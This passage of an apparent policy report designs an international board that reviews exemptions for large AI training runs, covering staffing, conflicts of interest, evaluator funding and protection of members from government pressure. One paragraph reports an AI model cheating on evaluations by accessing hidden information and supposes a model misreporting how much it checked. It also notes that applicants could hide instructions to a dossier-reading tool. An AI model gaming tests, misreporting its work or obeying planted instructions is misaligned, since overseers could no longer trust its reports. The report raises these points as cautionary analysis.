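| Remedy | When it would help | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time salaried reviewers | Within a year | About $5.5 million a year for 11 |
| Academics on leave | At the start of an academic year | Moderate, and universities may share it |
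| Retired staff | Within months | Low |
| Training programmes | After two years or more | Moderate, with no early return |
| Rosters shared among states | Within months | Low |
| AI tools that read dossiers | At once | Low, plus the time to check their output |

The first money is best spent on full-time salaries. These free reviewers from the dependence on outside employers that weakened the methyl bromide committee, and the total is small next to METR's recent $71 million. Part-time reviewers at the same daily rate would save almost nothing, since 2,160 days would cost about $5.4 million. They would be cheaper only if someone else paid them, and whoever paid might expect something in return. Permanent staff have a drawback, though, because their knowledge goes out of date. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, someone who left a developer two years ago may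 misjudge what a training run can achieve.

Academics on leave can bring newer methods and are less likely to share a developer's outlook. A professor on a year's leave could work nearly as many days as a salaried reviewer. But few universities can run a thousand H100s for ten weeks, so academics will more often be suited to reviewing alignment, statistics or biology than pretraining.

Nuclear safety, virology and chip engineering have existed long enough to produce many experienced retirees, who could start reviewing quickly. Large language models are so new that hardly anyone has retired from training them, except employees whose shares made them rich enough to stop working. Those people would have the right experience, but the board would need to know whether they still owned the shares.

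Training programmes are the only remedy on the list that adds new specialists, but they are too slow to help in a board's first years. METR's record gives a rough idea of the pace. If the board began with four qualified reviewers and grew by 25 percent a year, it would take about four and a half years to reach 11. Having trainees work beside experienced reviewers on real dossiers could shorten that time, although it would slow the reviews at first.

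Shared rosters would let a state without a virologist borrow one from another state. They work well for specialists whom the board may need in only one case in ten. For forecasters, they would overstate how many people are available, because several states would list the same few. A METR researcher on three national rosters can still do only one person's work. Governments might also lend their own employees, but it may be unclear whose orders those employees would follow.

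AI tools could save the most time if they worked. If reading and cross-checking took 40 of the 90 days spent on each dossier and a tool halved that, the annual total would fall to 1,680 days, or the work of between eight and nine full-time staff. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarise information too sensitive for auditors to see directly. However, nobody appears to have published a test in 2026 of how reliably such tools find flaws in a training plan or safety case.

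Findings about the underlying models call for caution. According to Business Standard, METR caught an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheating on difficult evaluations by accessing hidden information. A model that takes forbidden shortcuts on a test might also report that it had checked 5,000 pages when it had checked 500, although METR's finding doesn't measure how well a model reads documents. The applicant could also write its dossier to suit the tool, or hide instructions to the tool in the dossier. The tool's developer might be the applicant or one of the applicant's competitors.

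A board can still use AI to search for contradictions, for example between the declared FLOP and the chip logs, because a person can verify each one in minutes, so a false alarm wastes little of a reviewer's time. It should not use AI to decide which pages reviewers can skip, because nobody will know if the tool misses a flaw in a section that no person reads.

For the invented workload, the best mix is probably to employ the seven technical experts full time and everyone else part time. The seven would supply 1,400 days, and the four independent members would supply 160, at 40 days each. Fifteen specialists on a roster could cover the remaining 600 days at the same rate. The board would then need 26 people instead of 54, and the salaried experts could cover the training fields, where a roster is weakest.

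If dossiers turned out to need 400 days each, the same 26 people could finish only about five a year. The board should then review five properly and let the others wait. The prohibition stays in force in the meantime, so a shortage of reviewers delays applicants but doesn't let an unexamined run go ahead. Unexamined runs could go ahead if the board's silence counted as approval, as it does for smaller runs in the If Anyone Builds It draft.

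## Conflict-of-interest rules for members

A board needs conflict-of-interest rules because few people will accept its findings if its members stand to gain from them. However, these rules shrink an already small pool of reviewers. As under the ozone treaty's current rules, the appearance of bias can be enough to create a conflict, even if the member has done nothing wrong.

### Which rule suits which interest

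A board can handle conflicts of interest in six ways. Exclusion keeps a person off the board, while divestment lets the person join after selling the interest. Recusal removes a member from a single case. Disclosure lets the member stay but requires them to tell others about the interest. A cooling-off period requires a wait between working for a developer and reviewing it, and rotation moves a reviewer to other applicants after a few years.

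| Interest | Example in the invented medical case | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and options | A forecaster owns shares in the applicant | Divestment, or exclusion if the shares cannot be sold |
| Past employment | An engineer trained the applicant's earlier models | Cooling-off period, then disclosure |
| Hoped-for employment | A member is discussing a job with the applicant | Recusal at once, and a cooling-off period after leaving the board |
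| Research money | The applicant pays for a professor's computing | Disclosure, and recusal from the applicant's cases |
| Family ties | A member's wife works for the applicant | Disclosure and recusal |
| Work for a rival | A doctor advises another medical AI company | Exclusion while the work lasts |
| Public commitment | A member has campaigned for or against a halt | Disclosure, and a balance of views among members |
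| Long contact | A member has reviewed the applicant's last four dossiers | Rotation |

A rule that lets members keep small shareholdings should not extend to options, which can gain far more than shares of the same value when the share price rises. If an approval raised the applicant's share price from $100 to $101, a member with $200,000 in shares would gain $2,000. A member with 20,000 options to buy shares at $90, also worth $200,000 if exercised at the $100 price, would gain $20,000.

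The bias from working for a rival is harder to predict. The rival might want the board to refuse the medical run, so that it faces less competition, or to approve it, so that it can cite the case in its own application. Almost every frontier developer competes with the others, so a member who worked for one would have to withdraw from most cases. It is simpler to exclude such people from the board.

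A member's hope of a future job with a developer is the hardest interest to detect because there may be no document or payment to declare. A reviewer who would like to work for a developer may go easy on it without anyone mentioning a job. A two-year ban on joining an applicant after leaving the board would weaken this incentive. It would also discourage recruits, so the board might have to compensate members for it. Paying half of METR's top advertised salary for two years would come to about $500,000 per person.

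Developers have their own reason to accept such bans. Charnock and colleagues list contractual cooling-off periods among the ways to protect a developer's intellectual property from evaluators who work on its premises. The same clause could stop a reviewer from taking secrets to a competitor and from being lenient with a developer in the hope of a job there.

Public positions on AI call for a lighter rule. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators may hold values and views about AI as long as they do not prejudge the finding, and call for more research on how to gauge ideological conflicts. Excluding everyone with a published opinion on a halt would remove many of the people who have thought hardest about the risks. The board could instead ask each candidate to describe one dossier that would persuade them to clear a run and another that would persuade them to refuse it, and anyone who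 cannot describe both should not have a vote.

### What existing rules cover

The EU's Scientific Panel has some of the most detailed conflict-of-interest rules for AI reviewers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members, during their two-year term, from working for a provider of AI systems or models, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) applies the ban from the time of application, so someone who left a developer the day before applying could still be eligible.

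Other interests do not disqualify anyone automatically. On the declaration form attached to the call, candidates list jobs, consultancies, seats on decision-making bodies and research support over the past five years. They also declare current investments that exceed €10,000 or carry at least 5 percent of a company's votes, and whether they have given expert testimony for an interested organisation or held a position that involved defending an opinion in the field. If officials decide that an interest amounts to a conflict, they can reject the candidate or appoint them with restrictions, such as staying out of certain discussions and votes.

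This approach keeps more experts available than a list of absolute bans would, but it gives officials a lot of discretion. The form also defines close family narrowly, as a spouse or registered partner, children and parents. Members would therefore report an unregistered partner or a brother who works at a developer only under a general question about anything else that might undermine their independence. The European Commission publishes members' declarations but takes technical steps to keep them out of search results, so a journalist searching for a member's name may not find them.

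The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) is stricter about some interests. EFSA's *Trusted science* describes unconditional restrictions on people who work for the food industry or hold financial investments, in addition to case-by-case screening by its legal department. An exemption board should place the same kind of restriction on shares in frontier developers, so that officials don't have to judge, for example, how much $50,000 in shares would influence a virologist on the board.

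The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI, has also issued a standard for evaluators, AEF-1. According to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), it covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues recommend its equity rule, which requires evaluators to withdraw if they or an immediate family member directly hold shares in the company under evaluation. The rule would remove a member who owned shares in the medical applicant but would not cover shares in the applicant's closest rival.

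AEF-1 does not forbid payment by developers. SecureBio, a forum member that tests models for biological risks, accepts money from some companies to cover its costs and declines it from others. It discloses in its public reports whether it was paid, never lets funding depend on the results and gives developers no organisational or financial control over its work. Those terms suit an outside team that the board might hire for detailed testing, but they are too weak for voting members, who should take no money from developers.

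Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI companies to disclose all financial relationships and to observe cooling-off periods when they move between industry and auditing. They draw on other industries, including financial auditing, where the law sets specific time limits. The US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires the partner in charge of a company's audit to hand over to another partner after five years. It also bars an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit as an employee of the firm during the previous year.

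The act also bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron, the energy company that collapsed the following year, and about $27 million for other work there. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that AI evaluators should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

Under EU law, an auditor that gets more than 15 percent of its fees from one listed company for three years in a row must tell that company's audit committee and discuss the risk to its independence. If the same threshold applied to testing firms, a firm could earn 14 percent of its revenue from each of six developers, or 84 percent in total, without reaching it. An exemption board should therefore also limit a contractor's combined income from frontier developers.

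### The UN panel's missing declarations

The first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in 2026, did not include individual members' interests. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the omission in July in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The report names the panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave or on what conditions. The critics stress that this is not evidence of capture and that they do not doubt the members' integrity, but they object that the public has to take the panel's independence on trust.

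Tucker and colleagues compare how three bodies handle declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations. WHO discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. For the UN panel, Tucker and colleagues prefer itemised public declarations, a conflicts committee and rules on recusal. They also disclose that Dignum, a co-author, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

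The panel does not seem to have published a reply. Its defenders could say that members serve in a personal capacity and only write reports, so an undisclosed interest would do less harm than on a board with power over training runs. That defence is less convincing because the panel's French member works for a developer, Google DeepMind. Readers can allow for that job because it is public knowledge, but not for consultancies or shares that no one has listed.

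An exemption board's findings could be worth billions of dollars to an applicant, so the board should publish itemised declarations of members' interests and a record of every recusal. Members may forget an interest or hide it, so a small committee from outside the board should check the declarations against company filings and grant records.

### Do conflicts change votes?

The best evidence on conflicts of interest comes from outside AI. Expert committees advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve new drugs. Members' votes and many of their financial ties are public, so researchers can compare the two.

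*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 drug committees between 2001 and 2004. At least one voting participant disclosed a conflict in 73 percent of the meetings, but only 1 percent of committee members withdrew. Some kinds of conflict were weakly associated with votes. Excluding everyone with a conflict would not have changed the result of any meeting.

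Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) used a larger sample and separated different kinds of ties. It covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. Pham-Kanter compared members with and without financial ties using odds ratios. (The odds of a yes vote are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no.) The last column below assumes that a member without ties would support the drug's maker (the sponsor) half the time.

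| Member's ties | Odds ratio for supporting the sponsor | Chance of a yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

The results for members tied only to the sponsor were statistically significant, while the result for members who also had ties to competitors was not. One explanation is that someone with many clients has little reason to favour one of them. Another is that companies compete for the most respected experts, who may be harder to influence.

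This contrast is uncertain. The reported significance level implies that the true odds ratio for members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.75. That range includes the 1.49 found for members tied only to the sponsor, so ties to competitors may not make members more neutral. The study also cannot show that money changed anyone's mind, because sponsors may hire experts who already like their products. This matters less for a board, since the applicant gains a favorable vote either way.

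The finding on multiple ties may not apply to AI. A drug company's competitors usually lose when the FDA approves its product, so a member's ties to several companies can create opposing incentives. Frontier developers might all gain from a generous precedent, so if a member has money from five of them, all five ties could favor approving the medical run. An exemption board should not assume that ties to several developers are harmless because they appeared harmless in drug reviews.

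A few biased votes can greatly change the odds of approval when the evidence is doubtful. Suppose each of the 11 voting members has an even chance of voting to clear the medical run, and eight votes are needed. If they vote independently, the board clears the run 11 percent of the time. That rises to 15 percent if three of them are linked only to a sponsor, and to 26 percent if those three sit on the applicant's own advisory board. Lurie and colleagues found that no outcome would have changed, but an AI board might handle only 24 cases a year, and one mistaken approval could do great harm.

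### Who should pay the reviewers

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities they created. Kalkar and colleagues write that a bank that did not get the top rating, AAA, from one agency could go to another. Agencies that wanted repeat business therefore had a reason to be lenient. Securities full of risky loans received AAA ratings, investors relied on those ratings, and both the prices and the ratings fell when the housing market collapsed.

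Shopping for a favourable opinion would be a problem even if every evaluator were honest. Suppose three evaluators each wrongly clear one dangerous training plan in ten, and their errors are independent. A developer that takes a dangerous plan to all three has a 27 percent chance of getting at least one clearance. If it publishes only a favourable opinion, nobody else will know about the others.

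With only one exemption board, an applicant could not shop for a different one, but it could still commission several outside tests of its pilot model and include only the best result in its dossier. The board should therefore require the medical applicant to name every evaluator it approached and submit all their results, including those from tests the applicant stopped early.

Most evaluators of frontier models in 2026 work at the developer's invitation. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and each has since chosen its own. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic then joined with Accenture, a large consulting firm, to create a full-service evaluation practice, and that disputes over publishing findings already threaten the independence of the embedded evaluations. Accenture also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models,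 and an accounting firm in a similar position would have to ask whether its consulting work compromised its audit.

The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 provides for an external auditor. It also covers internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and Kalkar and colleagues regard it as endorsing the system in which companies choose and pay their own evaluators. An auditor could still find real faults under the accord, as METR did when it tested Anthropic's monitoring systems earlier that year. But a company can replace an auditor it finds too demanding, so an exemption board should not accept such an audit in place of its own review.

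An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the developer. METR takes no compensation for its evaluations of companies' models, which removes the clearest financial conflict, but it still needs access to unreleased models. A developer that disliked METR's last report could invite another evaluator instead. An evaluator's income and access should both depend on rules that the developer cannot change.

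Several proposals would have developers pay into a common fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, start an AI Assessment Fund with money from its founding members. This would be quick to set up, but the companies could stop contributing if they disliked the results. Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory and have a separate administrator choose and pay the evaluators. Companies could object to an evaluator who had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

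Compulsory fees would suit an exemption board better than voluntary funding, since developers have a strong interest in keeping it short of money. US law already requires listed companies to pay fees that support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, and drug companies pay the FDA to review their products. Meta, by contrast, put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board that hears appeals against its content decisions. Meta cannot take that money back, but the appeals board depends on the company for further funding.

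If the exemption board charged applicants the full cost of their reviews, the fee would be about $225,000 per dossier, based on the hypothetical workload of 24 dossiers and a cost of $5.4 million a year. At $2 an hour to rent an H100, the medical applicant would spend about $3.4 million on computing for its ten-week run, and the fee would add less than 7 percent to that. An applicant that wants to take an exceptional risk can reasonably bear that cost.

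Relying on these fees alone would create a new conflict of interest. If strict reviews deterred eight of the 24 applicants, the board would lose $1.8 million a year but still owe its seven full-time experts about $3.5 million. It might then become more lenient to attract applications. A fixed annual levy on every developer that trains models large enough that they must be reported would give the board the same income whether it approved all requests or none. Applicants could pay a smaller fee in advance for outside testing, which the board would not refund if it refused their request.

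How the board pays its members also matters. Kalkar and colleagues would not pay evaluators extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. The European Commission pays members of its Scientific Panel only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so a member who starts work on an alert about a dangerous model without being asked is not paid for it. An exemption board should pay members the same daily rate for writing a dissent or following up an unexpected concern as for assigned work.

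### Screening a roster of 60

Strict rules can leave a board with few eligible reviewers, as an invented roster of 60 qualified people illustrates. The board first bars 24 people who own shares or options in a frontier developer, then 12 more who worked for one in the past two years, and finally nine more whose research developers fund, leaving 15. The split by field is also invented, on the assumption that developers mostly employ people who train or align models.

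| Field | At the start | After barring shareholders | After the cooling-off rule | After barring developer-funded researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and RL | 14 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Alignment and interpretability | 12 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Security and cyber capabilities | 10 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Compute accounting | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Biology and chemistry | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Safety engineering | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
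| Medicine, statistics and economics | 8 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 36 | 24 | 15 |

Barring shareholders excludes more people than any other rule, including nine of the 14 who know how to train large models. Many of them would know from experience how training runs go wrong. The rule is still the easiest to defend, because a shareholder in the applicant has a direct financial stake in the decision. Some of those barred could become eligible again by selling their shares, although private companies often restrict sales.

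The cooling-off rule excludes the people with the most recent knowledge. It also leaves the board with only one compute specialist, and if that person fell ill, nobody could check the medical applicant's chip logs. But without the rule, someone who left the applicant six months ago might end up reviewing a training run they helped design.

Barring developer-funded researchers harms the board's work the most, even though it removes the fewest people. None of the remaining 15 could judge whether the medical model was deceiving its testers, although they could fill all 11 voting seats and their declared interests would raise little concern. The board would have to borrow an alignment expert or return "unable to assess" on every dossier.

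The influence of developer funding also varies with how much a researcher depends on it. A professor who received $5,000 in free computing from one developer three years ago has much less reason to favour that developer than a professor whose whole laboratory depends on it. The board should exclude researchers whose salary or laboratory depends on developers, even if many developers share the cost. It should let other researchers with developer funding serve, but it should publish the amounts and recuse these members from cases brought by their funders.

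If all nine researchers met that condition, the board would have 24 reviewers, two fewer than the 26 it needs for the hypothetical workload. Divestment could close the gap. Suppose six of the 24 shareholders could sell their shares, had not worked for a developer in the past two years and took no research money from one. If they sold, the pool would grow to 30 without letting anyone keep a stake in the outcome.

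The board could also question some of the barred experts as witnesses, much as the methyl bromide committee lets some conflicted members answer technical questions. An engineer who left another developer last year could explain in writing why training runs of this size tend to fail, stating the conflict at the top. The engineer should not see the applicant's dossier, since the former employer might benefit from its contents.

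## Protecting members from pressure by their own governments

Conflict-of-interest rules deal mainly with members' ties to developers, but governments have more ways to pressure their citizens than any company does. Suppose the hypothetical medical applicant's home country wants the training run approved, and member E in the matrix, a security engineer, is a citizen of that country on leave from a national laboratory.

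An official from a board member's own government could tell her how to vote. Her laboratory could pass her over for promotion or end her leave, and the government could withdraw the security clearance that her old job requires. It could also stop her from travelling to the board's meetings, prosecute her for revealing secrets in her findings, or threaten her parents. If all that failed, its diplomats could ask other states to help remove her from the board. Most of this works without an explicit threat, because she can foresee what might happen to her if she votes no.

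The limit of two voting members per country reduces the damage from government pressure but doesn't prevent it. When every voting member is as likely to vote yes as no, the board clears the run 11 percent of the time. That rises to 25 percent if a government can make its two nationals vote yes, and falls to 2 percent if it can make them both vote no.

### Legal protections and what they cover

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids the Secretary-General and staff to seek or receive instructions from any government. It also obliges every member state not to try to influence them. Staff take an oath to the same effect. The United Nations Administrative Tribunal's *Judgement No. 482* quotes its wording, under which they promise to act "with the interests of the United Nations only in view". (The tribunal heard disputes between the UN and its employees until 2009.)

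Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention bars the Director-General, inspectors and staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) from taking instructions from any government, and bars states from trying to influence them. The UN Charter has similar rules for UN staff, but the convention needed its own provisions because the OPCW is not part of the UN. A new AI agency like the one in the If Anyone Builds It draft would need its own provisions too.

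These articles cover staff, but a board would also have part-time members. The UN usually treats such people as "experts on mission", who carry out a task for the organisation without being its officials. Section 22 of the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations gives them the immunities they need to work independently. During the mission nobody may arrest them, seize their baggage or search their papers. They also have functional immunity, which protects them from legal action over what they say, write or do in their official role, even after the role ends. It doesn't cover private acts, so a government could accuse a member of tax evasion and arrest her once the mission was over.

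| Means of pressure | Rule that covers it |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Article 100, or Article VIII at the OPCW |
| Salary and promotion at home | None, once the member has gone home |
| Security clearance | None |
| Exit ban | Section 22 |
| Prosecution | Section 22, for official words and acts |
| Threats to family | Unclear |
| Campaign for removal | The member's terms of appointment |

National courts seldom help members who are denied a security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance.

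### American loyalty screening at the UN

In the early 1950s a US Senate subcommittee and a federal grand jury questioned Americans on the UN's staff about communist ties. Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, dismissed employees who refused to answer on the ground that they might incriminate themselves. In January 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on Americans who worked for the UN or wanted to, and the results went to the Secretary-General. Article 100 of the UN Charter was supposed to stop states from influencing staff this way, but it depended on Lie to resist the UN's host and largest contributor, and he gave way.

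The UN tribunal ruled for 11 of the dismissed employees in 1953. It ordered the UN to take four of them back, but Lie's successor, Dag Hammarskjöld, refused, so the four were awarded money instead. The United States objected even to the payments. The International Court of Justice then advised, by nine votes to three, that the General Assembly had no right to withhold the awards, and the UN paid them.

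The head of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, let the contracts of several American staff members expire after they refused to appear before a US loyalty board. The tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears staff disputes for many international bodies, ruled in their favour in 1955. The US continued its loyalty checks until 1986, when a federal court held them unconstitutional. A government can still easily use expiring contracts against staff, because the organisation doesn't have to dismiss anyone or give much of a reason.

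### Mazilu, Cumaraswamy and immunity at home

In 1984 the UN's human rights commission elected Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian nominated by his government, to a sub-commission of independent experts, which asked him for a report on human rights and young people. According to the International Court of Justice's *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22, of the Convention* (1989), he missed the 1987 session where he was due to present it, and Romania said that he had had a heart attack. Mazilu later wrote that he had been in hospital twice but was willing to come to Geneva, and that the authorities refused him a travel permit. He also said that officials had asked him to give up the report "voluntarily", and complained of strong pressure on himself and his family.

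The UN's telegrams did not reach Dumitru Mazilu, its Romanian special rapporteur, and its office in Bucharest could not find him. Romania said that any UN inquiry in Bucharest would be interference in its internal affairs. When his report reached Geneva by other routes in 1989, the government replied that he no longer had the "intellectual capacity" to write a proper one.

Romania argued that an expert's immunities began only when he set off on a journey for the UN, which would have let a government deny an expert immunity by keeping him at home. The Court unanimously found that Section 22 covers experts whether or not they travel. Experts can invoke it against their own country unless that country has made a valid reservation, a formal statement that it does not accept that part of the treaty. The Court also left it to the UN to decide whether Mazilu was still fit for the work. This matters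 for an exemption board because a government could otherwise remove a member by declaring her ill.

The UN had not asked the Court whether Romania had violated Section 22, and the Court did not say. In a separate opinion, Judge Jens Evensen argued that the protection must extend to an expert's family "to a reasonable extent". The Court gave its opinion on 15 December 1989. The Romanian revolution began the next day and brought down the government within a week, so it is not known whether that government would have complied.

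Ten years later the Court considered the case of Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer and the UN's investigator on the independence of judges. In 1995 he told a trade magazine about claims that certain businesses got special treatment in Malaysian courts. Companies and others sued him for defamation and demanded $112 million. The plaintiffs were private, but Malaysia's government became involved because its courts had to decide whether he was immune. The United Nations (1998) records that its lawyers asked the government in January 1997 to inform the courts promptly of his immunity.

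The Court found by 14 votes to 1 that Cumaraswamy was immune for what he said in the interview. The United Nations' *ICJ, in Advisory Opinion, Says Special Rapporteur of Human Rights Commission* (1999) summarises Malaysia's resulting duties. The government should have passed on the Secretary-General's finding that Cumaraswamy had spoken in his official role. The courts should have given that finding the greatest weight and decided the question of immunity first. The Court also said unanimously that he should not have to pay any costs that the Malaysian courts imposed.

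Section 30 of the 1946 convention required Malaysia and the UN to accept this opinion as decisive, although the Court's advisory opinions are not normally binding. Malaysia's government said it would abide by the opinion, according to the United Nations' *Applicability of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities* (1999). But Malaysiakini's *Last of defamation suits against UN Special Rapporteur to be withdrawn* reports that a court registrar refused to treat the opinion as binding. A High Court judge overruled the registrar in July 2000 and struck out one of the four suits, but he made each side pay its own costs, contrary to the opinion. The plaintiffs moved to drop the other three suits in 2001.

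Even this slow route might not be available for a Chinese member of an AI board, because China has a reservation to Section 30, as Romania did. The UN could still ask the Court for an opinion, as it did for Mazilu, but China would not have to accept it. The treaty that creates the board should therefore include an article that makes rulings on members' immunity binding, and allow no reservations to it.

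### Seconded Soviet and Chinese staff

Secondment is the loan of an employee by a government or company, which usually keeps the right to recall them. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet citizen, joined the UN's Russian translation service in 1977. His last contract, which ran to December 1983, described him as seconded by the Soviet government. His manager planned to request an extension, but on 9 February 1983 Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summaries of Judgments, Advisory Opinions and Orders*.

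The Secretary-General refused to renew Yakimetz's contract on the grounds that it was limited to his secondment, which had ended. The UN tribunal rejected Yakimetz's appeal in 1984. The International Court of Justice let this result stand in 1987 because it found no error on a question of law relating to the UN Charter (*Application for Review of Judgment No. 333*).

Three Chinese reporters, Rong Qiu, Kefu Zhou and Jiping Yao, did better in 1990. They had passed a UN examination in 1984, and their five-year contracts also said they were on secondment. In May and June 1989 their department recommended them for posts that could lead to permanent careers. They then took part in protests against China's handling of the student demonstrations in Beijing. In August the UN asked China to extend the secondments by two years. China agreed to a little over three months, until the end of the year, and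 promised to suggest successors.

The three asked for career appointments and offered to resign from any Chinese government post. They also said that China's mission to the UN had been making its nationals hand over salary, and that they were losing their jobs for refusing. Chinese officials repeatedly telephoned the UN's director of staff administration or sought him out in conference rooms. He turned the three down in December, and the UN later defended the refusal by saying that Chinese diplomats had to be confident their speeches were reported fairly.

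The United Nations Administrative Tribunal found no evidence that any of them had reported unfairly. It also found that the secondments were not genuine. A seconded employee has a job to go back to and keeps rights to promotion and a pension there, but the UN produced no document that gave the three any such rights. Zhou had never had a job before he entered the institute that trained him for the UN. The Secretary-General therefore had no right to defer to China. The tribunal ordered him to give the three career appointments or pay each three years' salary, a year more than its normal maximum. It did not rule on their claim about the salary payments because they had not first taken it through the proper procedure.

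In this judgment, the tribunal repeated an earlier ruling that in a genuine secondment the Secretary-General must take the government's decision into account. The three Chinese reporters won partly because their secondments were so poorly documented. A government that lends member E to an exemption board under a careful written agreement, with her old job and pension waiting for her, has a stronger legal claim to a say in how long she stays.

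### How the United States removed José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian, became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997. In May 2000 the member states renewed his appointment by acclamation for a second term ending in May 2005. In February 2002 the United States asked him to resign, accusing him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and damaging staff morale. Bustani has since said that the United States wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which could have led to inspections there and weakened the case for war.

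According to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, the United States put a no-confidence motion to the OPCW's Executive Council in March. The motion failed, with 17 votes in favour, 5 against and 18 abstentions, because it needed the support of two-thirds of all the Council's members. The United States then secured a special session of all member states, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. He complained that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed.

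The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision and that no tribunal could review it. The tribunal disagreed, holding that ending an international official's appointment early is an administrative decision even if the motives are political. It found the stated reason, a "lack of confidence", extremely vague. It reasoned that a fixed term would give no protection against pressure if states could dismiss the head of an organisation whenever they liked. It allowed that grave misconduct might justify removal, but only if the person could first present a defence to an independent and impartial body.

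In July 2003 the tribunal set the dismissal aside. It awarded Bustani the salary he would have earned until May 2005, less any payments he had received on leaving, plus €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back, but he had asked for €1 million in moral damages, which he intended to give to the OPCW's programme for developing countries. His successor stayed in office, so the United States had got what it wanted, and the OPCW as a whole had to pay the damages.

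The main pressure on Bustani came from outside Brazil, his own country. An exemption board therefore has to protect its members from every government, above all from the few that could make the scheme fail by leaving.

### Rulings that come too late

| Case | Dispute began | Ruling | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazilu | Missed session, August 1987 | December 1989 | 28 months |
| Chinese reporters | Refusal, December 1989 | May 1990 | 5 months |
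| Cumaraswamy | UN request to Malaysia, January 1997 | April 1999 | 27 months |
| Bustani | Dismissal, April 2002 | July 2003 | 15 months |

The medical applicant's run would take ten weeks. If a government forced a member's vote and the board cleared the run as a result, training would finish before even the fastest of these rulings. Courts can compensate the member afterwards, but they are too slow to protect the board's finding.

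Legal protections against government pressure depend on someone bringing a case. A member who hopes to run a national laboratory one day may vote to please the ministry that appoints its director, even if no official has mentioned the job. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids staff to take instructions from governments, but it can't stop them from guessing what their own government wants. Members who hope to work for a developer present a similar problem, but a cooling-off period is harder to apply to government jobs. In some countries, a two-year ban on public employment would keep a virologist out of most hospitals and universities.

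A determined state can also act against a member before anyone invokes the law. In 2018 Meng Hongwei, who was both president of Interpol, the international police organisation, and a Chinese vice-minister of public security, disappeared on a visit to China. Interpol received and accepted his resignation within about two weeks. In 2020 a Chinese court sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for bribery, on charges his wife calls political. Interpol had no way to check whether he had resigned freely. An exemption board should accept a member's resignation only after the member has confirmed it in person, outside their home country.

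### Terms, pay and removal

A single non-renewable term gives members one less reason to please their governments. In 2010, the European Court of Human Rights replaced renewable six-year terms for its judges with single nine-year terms. The 15-seat plan gave voting members four-year terms. Six years would be better for most of them, because members think most about their next job near the end of a term. With staggered terms, about three of the 11 voting members would be in their last year at any time if terms lasted four years, compared with about two if they lasted six.

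During a long term, a member's technical knowledge can go out of date. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, a capability that needs 10^24 FLOP when a member joins would need about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years and 1.4 × 10^21 after six. Members A, B and C, whose knowledge of large training runs ages fastest, should probably keep the four-year term. Longer terms would also keep lazy or mediocre members on the board for longer.

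Because the board pays its members, a government can't cut off a member's income during the term. A pension matters too, because a 55-year-old member who loses her state pension may never make up the loss. If the board paid 20 percent of each $500,000 salary into a pension fund, the seven full-time experts would cost another $700,000 a year. The half-pay that would compensate members for a cooling-off period would also support a member who can't return to her old job.

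The four independent members are more exposed to this pressure. Each would earn about $100,000 a year from the board for 40 days' work and would presumably get the rest of their income elsewhere, perhaps from a state university. Employing all four full time would cost another $1.6 million a year. A cheaper option is to choose people whose other income doesn't come from a government, though that rules out many doctors and academics. Pay also gives members little protection if their government makes them hand it over, as the Chinese reporters alleged. The board should forbid members to hand over their pay and let them report demands in confidence.

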